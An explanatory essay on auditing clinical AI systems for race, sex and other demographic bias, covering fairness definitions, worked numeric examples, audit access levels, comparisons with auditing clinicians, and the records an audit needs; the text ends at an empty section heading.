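# Using AI to audit clinical AI decisions for bias, and how this compares with auditing clinicians

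## What counts as bias in a clinical decision, and what an auditing AI does

Hospitals now use software to make or advise on decisions that clinicians used to make alone, such as how long a patient can safely wait in an emergency department, whether to order a scan, who receives an opioid, and who gets nurse visits after going home. A bias audit tests whether such decisions depend on a patient's race, sex, age or another protected attribute, meaning a characteristic that should not change the decision without a clinical reason. Some auditors use a second AI system (the auditor model) to help test the software (the audited system).

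Clinical AI systems learn from records of human care, so they can also learn its biases. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, review the evidence of unequal pain treatment. In the United States, racial and ethnic minority patients receive less treatment for pain than non-Hispanic White patients, and in one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of the women received an opioid, compared with 56% of the men. Whether a particular system has learned such a pattern has to be tested. Young and Matthews gave matched pain cases to 17 language models and found no difference by race or sex that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons across the panel. In a smaller study of four models, however, they could not exclude a gap of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

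### The decisions and the systems that make them

A single emergency visit contains most of the decisions at issue. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test harness that takes a language-model agent through one visit step by step. The agent sets a triage level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). It then orders blood tests and imaging, reads the results, chooses between admission and discharge, decides on intensive care, picks a level of pain relief from none to a strong opioid, and writes any referral. Early choices constrain later ones, so a difference in triage level can lead to a difference in the pain relief prescribed.

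Other decisions rest on risk scores, which turn a fixed list of facts about a patient into a probability. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) describes how three common scores are used. Discharge planners use a readmission score to decide who gets home nursing. Bedside nurses receive a sepsis alert and start screening and antibiotics. Intensive-care doctors use a mortality score to decide when to monitor a patient more closely and when to talk with the family about the goals of treatment. The harm from an error depends on how the score is used. A missed sepsis case can be fatal within hours, while a false sepsis alarm mostly wears out the staff. A false alarm from a mortality score can bring on an end-of-life conversation too early. An auditor therefore has to know what action follows a score before choosing which errors to compare.

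The list also includes image diagnosis by language models that accept pictures. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports that three commercial models changed some recommendations on the same dental X-rays when the prompt included a race or sex label. The effects were small, with the largest under 6% of the width of one answer category.

The type of system affects what an auditor must look for. A risk score has a fixed list of inputs, so anyone with the list can check whether it includes race. A language model reads whatever the note contains, including the patient's first name and the nurse's phrasing. Any of these can act as a proxy, meaning information that reveals a protected attribute without naming it. Hospitals still have reasons to want language models. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues,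 2026) found that in emergency triage they handled missing data and changes in the patient population better than conventional machine learning did.

### Differences with a clinical reason

Many differences in care are correct. For their audit *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped the patient's sex in emergency cases, but left 22 of 9,368 cases unchanged because the complaint was pregnancy-related or concerned the testes, ovaries, prostate or cervix. Bellibatlu and colleagues register in advance which direction of difference a clinician could defend for each combination of attribute and decision. Doing this in advance matters because an auditor who has already seen a gap can usually think of a clinical explanation for it. Some gaps have no such explanation. Omar and colleagues, as summarized in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, found that language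 models recommended advanced imaging more often when an otherwise identical patient was labeled "high-income".

The use of race is disputed, as the history of the equation for kidney function shows. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) traces that history. Older versions estimated kidney function from a blood test, age, sex and race, and the race term gave Black patients a higher estimate, meaning healthier kidneys. Critics objected that this made Black patients look healthier than they were and lowered their priority for a transplant, and many hospitals dropped the term. But without it, the equation tended to underestimate Black patients' kidney function, which created a risk of wrong diagnoses. Researchers then replaced race with a second blood marker, cystatin C, and the new estimates are approximately right.

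Coots and colleagues would judge such cases by the effect on patients, which is sometimes small. In their illustrative model for diabetes screening, adding race left 94% of recommendations unchanged and raised the estimated overall benefit by 0.2%. An audit can therefore establish that race changes a recommendation, but calling that change bias requires a further medical argument.

### Three questions an audit can ask

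This literature uses two definitions of bias, and a system can be biased under one but not the other. *FairMedQA* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions, defines bias by its cause, counting discriminatory or misleading outputs as biased when they arise from a sensitive attribute and lack clinical grounds. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines it by how groups fare, as systematic differences in performance between patient groups that lead to unfair or harmful outcomes. In practice, auditors have to choose something more specific to measure.

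Auditors can ask whether the attribute itself changes the decision. American law calls this disparate treatment, and *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) explains that the legal doctrine depends on discriminatory purpose. For software, the term means only that the decision differs because of the attribute. The usual test uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one case that differ only in how they describe the protected attribute. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions. It doesn't show which group is disadvantaged. A flip rate of 12% could mean that women get the worse decision in every flipped pair, or that women and men get it equally often. Some flips may also come from the system's own randomness.

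A system that never receives race as an input automatically passes that test, so auditors also ask whether equally needy patients fare differently. This second question comes from the legal concept of disparate impact, an unjustified difference in how groups fare, whether or not anyone used the attribute. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the United States Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose high-school diploma requirement for promotion shut out many Black employees and had little to do with doing the job. Jung and colleagues measure disparate impact as risk-adjusted disparity, the gap in decisions between groups of patients with the same estimated need or risk. The best-known medical example is a population-health score that predicted cost instead of illness and so passed over sicker Black patients. Proxies complicate this question because a home ZIP code, for example, is closely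 tied to race in segregated cities but may also carry real information about health.

Finally, auditors can check whether errors or calibration differ by group. A score is calibrated within a group if it matches how often the disease occurs, so that about 20% of the group's patients with a score of 20% turn out to have the disease. Errors are either missed cases, measured by the false-negative rate (the share of sick patients the system fails to flag), or false alarms, measured by the false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients it flags).

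### One set of patients, different answers

In an invented example, 200 patients have chest pain, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. Forty patients in group A and 20 in group B have heart disease that needs a specialist. A score that does not use group membership gives each patient a risk of either 60% or 10%, and the hospital refers everyone at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
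| Patients with the disease | 40 | 20 |
| Scored 60% and referred | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, have the disease | 36 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Scored 10% and not referred | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, have the disease | 4 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Sick patients missed | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Healthy patients referred | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Changing the group label on a patient's record never changes the system's decision, so the flip rate is zero. Patients at equal risk get the same decision, and the score is calibrated in both groups. Yet the system misses 40% of the sick patients in group B and 10% of those in group A.

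The hospital might then add a rule that it refers a high-risk patient only if the record shows an earlier visit to a cardiologist. In this example, all 60 high-risk patients in group A have had one, but only 10 of the 20 in group B have, and the disease is equally common with and without the visit. The flip rate is still zero, because the label doesn't affect the decision. But at the same 60% risk, all the patients in group A get a referral and only half of those in group B do. This is disparate impact without disparate treatment, and such a rule is plausible. Coots and colleagues cite research in which an earlier outpatient visit to a cardiologist was among the strongest predictors of admission to a hospital's cardiology service, and in which such visits were unequally distributed by race.

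Swapping the patient's sex can also reveal a disparity that barely appears when outcomes are compared between women and men. In *EQUITRIAGE*, when the swap changed the triage level that the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned, the female version was rated less urgent about twice as often as the male version. Yet at any given level, the shares of women and men whom the hospital went on to admit differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

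### Why the tests conflict

Suppose a disease is more common in one group of patients than in another, and a system misses the same share of sick patients and flags the same share of healthy ones in both groups. A larger share of the flagged patients would be sick in the group where the disease is more common. A flag would therefore mean a higher risk in that group, but calibration requires it to mean the same risk in both.

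The invented patients bear this out. Give group B the error rates of group A, and the hospital would refer 18 sick and 32 healthy patients from group B, so that a referral there would mean a 36% chance of disease against 60% in group A. Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper on scores that predict reoffending, gives the general relation:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false-negative rate)

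If positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is the same in two groups but the disease rate is not, the two error rates cannot both match. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a version for graded scores, which replaces equal error rates with two conditions: sick patients have the same average score in each group, and so do healthy patients. Scores can be calibrated and meet both conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same disease rate. They can come close to meeting all three requirements only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to clinicians' estimates too.

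Equalizing error rates between groups can harm patients, as an example from lung-cancer screening shows. Coots and colleagues applied one risk tool, with its recommended 2% threshold, to data from a large screening trial. The tool would have missed 10% of Black participants with cancer, 13% of White, 28% of Asian and 44% of Hispanic participants with cancer. Bringing every group to about 15% would require lowering the threshold to 1.1% for Hispanic participants and raising it to 2.3% for Black participants. Since the expected benefit of a scan equals its expected harm at 2%, the lower threshold would lead to scans for Hispanic participants who can expect more harm than good, and the higher one would deny scans to Black participants who can expect to benefit.

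That argument is strong if the risk estimates are right for every group. If the tool underestimates risk in Hispanic patients, the 44% is a real failure, and a lower threshold might partly correct it. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups whose mix of risks differs, so unequal performance does not prove unfairness. Equal performance does not prove fairness either, because biased data collection can distort the test data along with the training data. A gap in error rates is best treated as a reason to look for its cause.

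### What the auditor model does

Some audits don't need a second AI. *EQUITRIAGE*, for example, used a simple template to produce its swapped cases. When auditors do use a second AI, it does one or more of six jobs.

- It predicts need, so that auditors can compare patients who are equally ill. The worked example in Jung and colleagues comes from policing: a model trained on about a million police stops estimated each pedestrian's chance of carrying a weapon, and the researchers then compared how often officers frisked people with the same chance.
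- It writes paired cases. For their pain audit, Young and Matthews had the language model Claude help draft six cases, which one of them edited and no clinician reviewed.
- It judges answers. Free-text advice offers no yes or no to compare, and human experts can read only so much of it. A language model in this role is an LLM judge.
- It searches for biases that nobody named beforehand. An early tool, which Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2020) presented in *FairLens*, ranked 432 patient groups by how far a diagnosis-predicting model strayed from their records; an explanation program could then trace the errors in a chosen group to items in the patients' histories. Worst served were young Black men on Medicaid, for whom the model predicted too many mood disorders and too little schizophrenia. There were 16 of them.
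- It alters images. The dental audit changed the words around each X-ray and left the picture alone, whereas an image generator can change the picture itself.
- It copies clinicians. A model trained to reproduce their recorded decisions, called an emulator, can answer test cases in their place.

A finding of no disparity from any of these tests is ambiguous. Roy and colleagues point out that the printed output looks the same whether there is no disparity, the test covered the wrong features, or the group was too small to reveal a disparity.

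### Levels of access

An audit is also limited by the auditor's access to the system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs, run the system and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers the system learned in training), the activations (the values it computes for a given case) and the ability to train the system further. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probabilities behind each answer. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation and details of deployment.

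Black-box access is enough to measure a flip rate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that AI systems suit black-box auditing because anyone with access can query them repeatedly. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, since a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on just those. To answer the questions about equal need and error rates, an auditor also needs the hospital's records, because neither black-box nor white-box access shows which patients were really ill.

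## Why a machine's decision can be questioned in ways a clinician's cannot

An auditor can rerun a triage model on a past patient, changing only the patient's sex, and compare the two triage levels. The nurse who saw that patient cannot assess them afresh, and can only guess whether a different sex would have mattered. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) use this difference in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* to argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision, provided the law requires certain records. They write mostly about hiring, bail and college admissions, but include health care among the settings their argument covers.

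### Why a gap in human decisions is hard to explain

A gap in outcomes between groups does not show what caused it. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a real estate company that has hired fewer women than men. The women who applied had more schooling, and the men had more work experience. The company says it gave more weight to experience, but the women's lawyers say it came up with this reason afterwards. The managers judged each applicant as a whole and had no written rule, so no document can show which side is right.

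Statistics may not settle the question either. If a company has made 10 hires in five years and 20 qualifications might plausibly matter, nobody can find enough rejected women who match the hired men on all of them. Even good statistics describe groups rather than individual cases. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black defendant sentenced to death showed that Georgia imposed the death penalty more often when the offender was Black and the victim White, but the Supreme Court required proof that discrimination had affected his own sentence.

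The remaining option is to ask the people who decided, but they may lie or may not know why they decided as they did. "Telling More Than We Can Know", a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is about this second problem. In one line of experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but afterwards insisted that the others had made no difference, however the researchers put the question. Someone who doesn't know what drove a decision cannot reliably say what they would have decided for a different patient.

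### The trainer and the screener

"The algorithm" usually refers to two algorithms. The *screener* takes the facts about one person and returns a score. The *trainer* is the procedure that produced the screener from past cases. People design the trainer and choose which outcome it should predict, which facts it may use and which past cases it should learn from. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the screener follows more or less mechanically from those choices and adds no bias of its own.

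An auditor can test the screener, which scores each case, by changing one feature and running the case again, or by running a whole population through it and comparing the averages. To test the trainer, which builds the screener from data, the auditor can read its objective, inspect the data and try alternatives. Suppose a company trained its hiring model to predict first-year sales, and this shut out women. The auditor can train another model to predict sales over two years, see whether more women pass, and calculate how much the change would reduce sales. An outsider can repeat the training on the same data. If the result is much more accurate than the company's own model, the company was careless or tampered with its model. The auditor can also feed the trainer invented data in which Black applicants are the more productive group. If the resulting screener still ranks White applicants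 far higher, something in the trainer is wrong.

In an appendix the authors show how to divide a disparity among these design choices. Write Δ for the average in the advantaged group minus the average in the disadvantaged group. Then:

gap in scores = Δ(true outcome) + [Δ(chosen outcome) − Δ(true outcome)] + [Δ(ideal score from the available inputs) − Δ(chosen outcome)] + [Δ(actual score) − Δ(ideal score from the available inputs)]

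The terms cancel, so the equation always holds. It is useful because each bracket corresponds to one choice: the outcome, the inputs, or the training.

In an invented example, a score from 0 to 100 decides who gets extra nursing. True need averages 40 among White patients and 50 among Black patients, so an accurate score would average 10 points lower for White patients. The designers use cost as their measure of need, and cost averages 40 in both groups, which removes that 10-point difference. Missing inputs shift the scores another 2 points in White patients' favor, and poor training shifts them 1 more, so White patients score 3 points higher on average. An auditor who saw only the scores would report a 3-point gap, although the design shifted the scores by 13 points against Black patients, 10 of them through the use of cost.

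The division requires the true outcome, which neither designers nor auditors have. Auditors must use a substitute, such as a patient's number of chronic illnesses, so the division's accuracy depends on how well that substitute reflects the true outcome.

### A résumé experiment and a health algorithm

Mullainathan, one of the four authors, has audited both people and software, and he compares the two experiences in a newspaper essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019). For the first study, published in 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand invented a large bank of résumés and gave half of them distinctively Black names. They collected job advertisements every day, faxed applications, set up phone numbers with voice mail and waited for employers to call. It took months to get a single data point. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks.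 The result showed bias on average, but did not show that any one company was at fault.

The second study, from 2019, examined the population-health score that predicted cost instead of illness. Health systems used it to choose patients for extra help, and it affected roughly 100 million people in the United States. Mullainathan likens the work to showing the algorithm hundreds of thousands of patients, noting its decision on each, and comparing the results by race. Black patients received lower scores than equally sick White patients because less money is spent on their care. Removing the bias would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who got the extra help.

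The contrast is real, but some of it has little to do with whether a person or a machine made the decision. The health researchers had access to both the algorithm and the patients' records, which Mullainathan (2019) called very rare in a talk that year, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*. The employers in the résumé study gave no access. The studies also asked different questions: the résumé study asked whether a name changed the decision, and the health study asked whether equally sick patients fared alike. Researchers with good records can ask the second question about human decisions too, and Jung and colleagues designed their measure of unjustified disparity for both human and algorithmic decisions.

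Counterfactual pairs would also not have exposed the cost problem if the system did not receive race as an input. The comparison with health records exposed it, and the written objective explained it. The advantage of software is therefore mainly that an auditor can test a change to an individual case and look up what the designers told the system to predict, whereas clinicians have no written objective to look up.

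### The conditions

Kleinberg and colleagues say their claim holds only if someone stores every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and lets outsiders examine it and experiment with it. They warn that without these safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their follow-up paper, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), repeats the condition and adds that algorithms "as applied today" can increase the risk of discrimination.

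Public agencies often lack the staff to build a prediction system, so they buy one from a company that wants to keep the system's workings secret. The company can then charge heavily for updates, and an agency that cannot pay keeps using a model trained on data from conditions that no longer exist. A score can also look more objective than an official's judgment, which may discourage people from questioning it.

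Storing a model is technically easy if it is trained once and then left alone. It is harder for systems that retrain constantly, such as web search, where the company may keep no copy of the version that made a given decision. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the costs could be large. They cite as a precedent the American law, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, that required firms to record every transaction in a swaps market of about $400 trillion. Mullainathan wants a similar arrangement for algorithms that would protect commercial secrets, along with a well-funded regulator that has trained auditors.

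The law requires only part of the scrutiny that software allows. Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems will have to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But neither the Act nor other regulations explicitly require transparency about a system's fairness, according to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025). New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that this audit reports selection rates by group, while a rejected candidate needs to know which factors decided the individual case. Auditors can already gather group rates for human decisions. The rule does not require them to examine what determined an individual decision, which is the main thing software makes possible.

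### Unreadable code, unreliable reasons and human overrides

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that an auditor can attribute a disparity without reading an algorithm's code, because the auditor needs only the data, the objective and the outputs. They accept the objection that nobody can read these systems and go further than most critics, saying that in general it is mathematically impossible to learn what an algorithm will do without running it.

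This is a good reply for a risk score with a fixed list of inputs. A language model is harder to cover, because an auditor can test only a small share of the notes a hospital might produce. The rest of the argument also fits language models less well, because Kleinberg and colleagues were considering systems that predict one stated outcome, and they say that other kinds of algorithm need their own analysis. A language model learns largely by predicting text, an objective that doesn't specify who should get a scan, so its design documents contain no equivalent of the cost label. The auditor can still change the patient's sex and run the case again, though the model may change its answer even when the case is identical.

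Unlike a risk score, a language model can write out reasons for its answer. BMJ's *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025) calls this "reasoning transparency" and distinguishes it from knowing how the model works internally. The written reasons may be no more reliable than a person's, and can leave out what influenced the answer. Separate programs that explain a model's decisions have a similar weakness. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes one called LIME, which varies the inputs, records the outputs and fits a simpler model to the pattern. The resulting explanation might be "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu", which is easy to understand but is not how the original system reached its decision.

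In some experiments, people explain their own choices no better than models do. In one that Peters recounts, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other picture. Most didn't notice the switch, and they sincerely explained a choice they had not made. Auditors can address this problem by using stated reasons as a source of hypotheses and testing them by changing the case. They can run these tests on the model regardless of what it writes about itself.

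Overrides are a more serious difficulty in hospitals, where software often advises and a clinician decides. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) is about cases in which the two disagree. In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) call for medical AI that lets practitioners understand its recommendations and engage with them critically, which presumably means rejecting some. Each rejection replaces the software's recommendation with a human decision, which is harder to examine. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that, with proper regulation, an auditor can at least see exactly where people overrode the algorithm. A hospital that logs both the recommendation and the final decision can therefore learn from the log whether nurses overrule the software more often for one group, but not why. An audit of the software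 alone can find no bias even when patients receive unequal care.

Researchers can experiment on human behavior too. The résumé study did so, and researchers also give clinicians invented cases. Kleinberg and colleagues' statement that it is impossible to scrutinize a human decision-maker's construction or experiment with their behavior is therefore too strong. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that lawyers can examine the members of a committee through affidavits, testimony and tests for bias, but that this almost certainly costs more than examining a decision model.

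### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Even if software can reveal more than people can, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) think it is mostly unfair for the law to demand more of it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, they object to the kind of rule that a committee of the British House of Lords proposed in 2018. That rule would prohibit the use of any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee was willing to give up some accuracy for this in fields that included medicine.

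Zerilli and colleagues object that no judge or doctor meets that standard. People justify decisions with practical reasons, meaning the beliefs and aims that make an action sensible, and nobody expects them to explain what their neurons did. Software can supply something comparable by showing how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result, as when an insurer tells a driver that fewer night trips would have earned a cheaper rate. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the transparency required should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. But they accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

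Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* with two arguments for a double standard, one of which concerns design. A faulty sensor led the control system of Lion Air Flight 610 to push the plane's nose down before the crash that killed 189 people. Explaining this by saying the system "believed" the plane was climbing would leave out the important fact that its designers had let so much depend on a single sensor. People choose how software is designed and can inspect and change it, so they bear more responsibility for it than for the wiring of another person's brain.

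The other argument concerns systems that have no reasons a person could understand. An image classifier may rely on an arithmetical combination of pixel colors that corresponds to nothing people have a word for. No one can then state its practical reasons, and its decisions can be explained only in terms of its design. This applies directly to software that reads X-rays.

Peters also defends the reasons people give for their decisions. People often feel bound by a reason once they have given it, and adjust their conduct to match. A doctor who tells colleagues that she prescribes by pain score has some motive to do so next time. Programs that explain AI decisions do not commit the system to anything. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent than machines. Because the argument concerns future conduct, it is little help to an auditor trying to find out why the doctor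 refused an opioid last month.

For bias audits, the design argument seems stronger. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that one justification for a double standard was missing because, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms have greater potential for transparency than people. Kleinberg and colleagues made that argument soon afterwards. Both sides agree that transparency is worth having where it is easy to provide. A patient may deserve the same sort of explanation from a doctor as from a program, but an auditor asks the program's owner for stored data and repeated runs because the owner can provide them.

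Holding machines to a higher standard does harm if it keeps better systems out of use. In work summarized by The Psychologist, researchers argue that strict rules for accurate but inscrutable algorithms could harm social welfare when the alternative is less accurate people whom "we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine's writer rightly adds that the algorithms' greater accuracy has to be shown first.

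### Easier to detect, easier to fix, less biased

People who are optimistic about algorithms often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. One is that bias is easier to detect in an algorithm than in a clinician. The argument for that claim, given above, depends on access and records.

The claim that bias in software is easier to fix rests largely on the health algorithm. The researchers contacted its manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had about 48,000 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. A revised version cut that excess by 84%, Mullainathan reported, though this does not show how patients fared under the new version. Training people to overcome implicit bias, by contrast, appears to have a modest effect at best. But the algorithm was a favorable case, because the company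 cooperated and the designers could replace a single mistaken choice of label. An auditor who finds that a language model rates women's cases as less urgent has no single label to correct.

Being easy to audit does not make an algorithm fair, or less biased than people. The health algorithm was easy to audit and badly biased. Kleinberg and colleagues say the benefits depend on getting the objective and the data right. Their main example is a simulation of bail decisions in New York, in which an algorithm's ranking of defendants could have reduced the jail population by 42% without increasing missed court dates. Most of those in jail were Black or Hispanic, so those groups would have gained most. According to Mullainathan, however, the algorithm did slightly worse than the judges on racial disparity when the researchers held the release rate at the judges' level. It did better only after they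 required equal release rates for all races, which reduced the overall gain only slightly.

Auditors will find more of the bias in whichever decision-maker is easier to test, which can distort the comparison. Amazon reportedly abandoned a hiring algorithm that favored men, but Mullainathan points out that this left in place the human hiring process the algorithm had learned from. Similarly, a hospital that withdraws a biased triage model cannot know whether patients are better off until it has also tested the nurses' decisions.

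## The access, records and patient data an audit needs

Before testing a hospital's AI system, an auditor needs the system as the hospital runs it, a log of its past decisions, and records of who the patients were and what happened to them. If any of these is missing, the auditor can't draw some conclusions. Vendors and hospitals don't always keep this material, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues wanted the law to require them to.

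### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a five-stage procedure for hospitals and developers, adapted from a method that companies use to audit their own AI. The auditor first writes down what the system is for and what effect it should have on patients. In the second stage, the auditor traces how data reach the system and what staff do with its output, lists what could go wrong, and ranks the risks by severity and frequency. The auditor uses this ranking only to decide what to test first, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of safety. The third stage is to collect documents, data and, if possible, the model, and the fourth is to test the system. In the last stage, the hospital decides whether to keep using the system, add human checks, restrict it to certain patients or withdraw it.

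One example is an audit of a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The auditor went through the system's errors one at a time and noticed that many came from patients with abnormal bones or joints. Nobody had labeled those patients in the data, so the auditor had to find and label them all. The system was wrong in 50% of these cases, compared with 2.5% overall. A bias audit can likewise compare only groups that someone has labeled.

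An audit also needs records of the care patients received. Liu and colleagues describe a system for detecting collapsed lungs that scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.94 on X-rays that showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung, and 0.77 on the rest. The system had partly learned to recognize patients whom doctors had already treated. An auditor would need labels showing which X-rays had a drain to find this difference.

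Liu and colleagues say a gap between subgroups should be confirmed in a larger sample, because the groups are often small and many comparisons produce false alarms. They give the full training data low priority because a model's errors on those data reveal little about its errors in use, and a description of the dataset can show which kinds of patients are scarce in it. They also think black-box access gives an auditor most of the benefit of white-box access. Casper and colleagues disagree, as described earlier. Liu and colleagues' position is weakest when the bias depends on something the auditor has not thought to vary.

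### The version, the settings and the prompt

The 2022 procedure was designed mainly for systems that classify images. Under it, auditors request at minimum the model's version, and also a diagram of the data's path from capture to the model, including any data discarded on the way. Auditors need more information for language models, because the same model can give different answers under different instructions. They also need the settings that control randomness and length, the standing instructions that the vendor or hospital adds to every case, any guidelines or past notes that the software retrieves, and any rules that alter the answer before a clinician sees it. Auditors have also added tests, such as running the identical case repeatedly and following an agent through a whole emergency visit, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do.

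An auditor needs the exact model version to know which system a result describes. Suppose a vendor replaces its model halfway through the period an audit covers. If the old model had an 8-point gap between women and men and the new one has none, the gap in the combined log will be about 4 points, which is wrong for both models. Recording the product name is not enough, because a vendor can change the model without changing the name.

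Auditors need the prompt and the surrounding software to test the hospital's product rather than the model alone. If the software removes names before a note reaches the model, a test using first names could find a bias that no patient there encounters. The software might also add a line giving every patient's age, sex, race and insurance, and a test using only the notes would miss its effect. Young and Matthews's comparison of 17 models is useful to a hospital choosing between them, but it cannot replace a test of what the hospital installs.

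### Decision logs and outcomes

A useful log records the input exactly as the system received it, the output, the time, and what the clinician then did. Auditors need the input to rerun a past case and the clinician's decision to tell whether the output affected the patient.

Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, shows why an auditor needs both the AI's output and the final decisions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post based partly on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. An auditor who saw only the AI's output would greatly overestimate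 refusals, and the final decisions alone would not show which requests the AI had approved. Comparing both approval rates by race would show whether a gap began with the AI or with the reviewers.

Outcomes are what happened to patients afterwards, such as a confirmed diagnosis or an admission. Auditors need them to compare error rates or to compare equally sick patients. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals often don't establish the right answer for each case in routine use. Auditors then have to rely on adverse-event reports and user complaints, and should state the limits of both.

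Recorded outcomes can also contain the bias the auditor is looking for. Tradeoffs, a health-policy podcast, reported on a team at Duke University that built a model to predict sepsis in children. The team spent a month defining sepsis by vital signs and laboratory tests, because billing data are often incomplete. They also checked repeatedly that the model worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups. Nearly three years in, a colleague showed them that Duke's doctors took longer to order blood tests for Hispanic children who turned out to have sepsis than for White children. The model could therefore have learned from the records that sepsis develops later in Hispanic children.

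After weeks of further testing, the team concluded that the model predicted sepsis equally early for all the children. The team's lead data scientist guessed that Duke had treated too few cases for the model to learn the doctors' delay. But if auditors measure from the recorded time of diagnosis, and doctors diagnosed one group late, a late prediction for that group will look on time.

### Missing and misrecorded race, ethnicity and language

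The colleague at Duke had two explanations for the delay. Doctors might have taken illness in Hispanic children less seriously, or the need for an interpreter might have slowed them down. To tell these apart, an audit needs records of each family's language and whether the family needed an interpreter, because records of ethnicity alone would show the delay but not help explain it.

An audit that compares real patients needs records of attributes such as race, but one that uses counterfactual pairs doesn't, because the auditor writes the attribute into each case. If staff leave the race field blank more often for patients who arrive unconscious or speak little English, the patients with a recorded race aren't representative, and excluding the others can hide a gap between groups or create a false one. Recorded entries may also be wrong, for example when a clerk guesses race from a patient's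 appearance.

When records don't include race, auditors can infer it from surnames and addresses, using census figures on how common each group is among people with that name or in that neighborhood. This can make the gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is. In an invented example, a town has 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients, all with the same need for a scan. The North neighborhood has 800 Black and 200 White patients, and the South neighborhood has 200 Black and 800 White patients. The auditor knows only the addresses. Hospital A scans 60% of White patients and 40% of Black patients, wherever they live. Hospital B scans 60% of patients from South and 40% from North, whatever their race.

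| Gap between White and Black patients, in percentage points | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 20 | 12 |
| Everyone in North counted as Black, everyone in South as White | 12 | 20 |
| Everyone counted as 80% their neighborhood's majority and 20% the other group | 7.2 | 12 |

At Hospital A, the first method puts 200 patients of the wrong race in each group, which pulls the two averages together. At Hospital B, it compares the neighborhoods and reports the difference as a racial gap. Weighting patients by probability gives the right answer at Hospital B. But it assumes that Black and White patients from the same neighborhood get the same treatment, so it is worst at detecting direct discrimination and misses almost two-thirds of the gap at Hospital A.

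Knowing how often the guesses about patients' race are wrong is not enough to correct the estimated gap. The guesses are wrong for 20% of patients in each assumed group, so the standard correction divides the estimated gap by 1 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.6. This changes Hospital A's estimate from 12 to the correct 20, but changes Hospital B's from 20 to 33, when the true gap is 12. The auditor needs to ask a random sample of patients from each neighborhood for their race, then compare the hospital's decisions about those same patients.

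### Audits that the vendor runs or pays for

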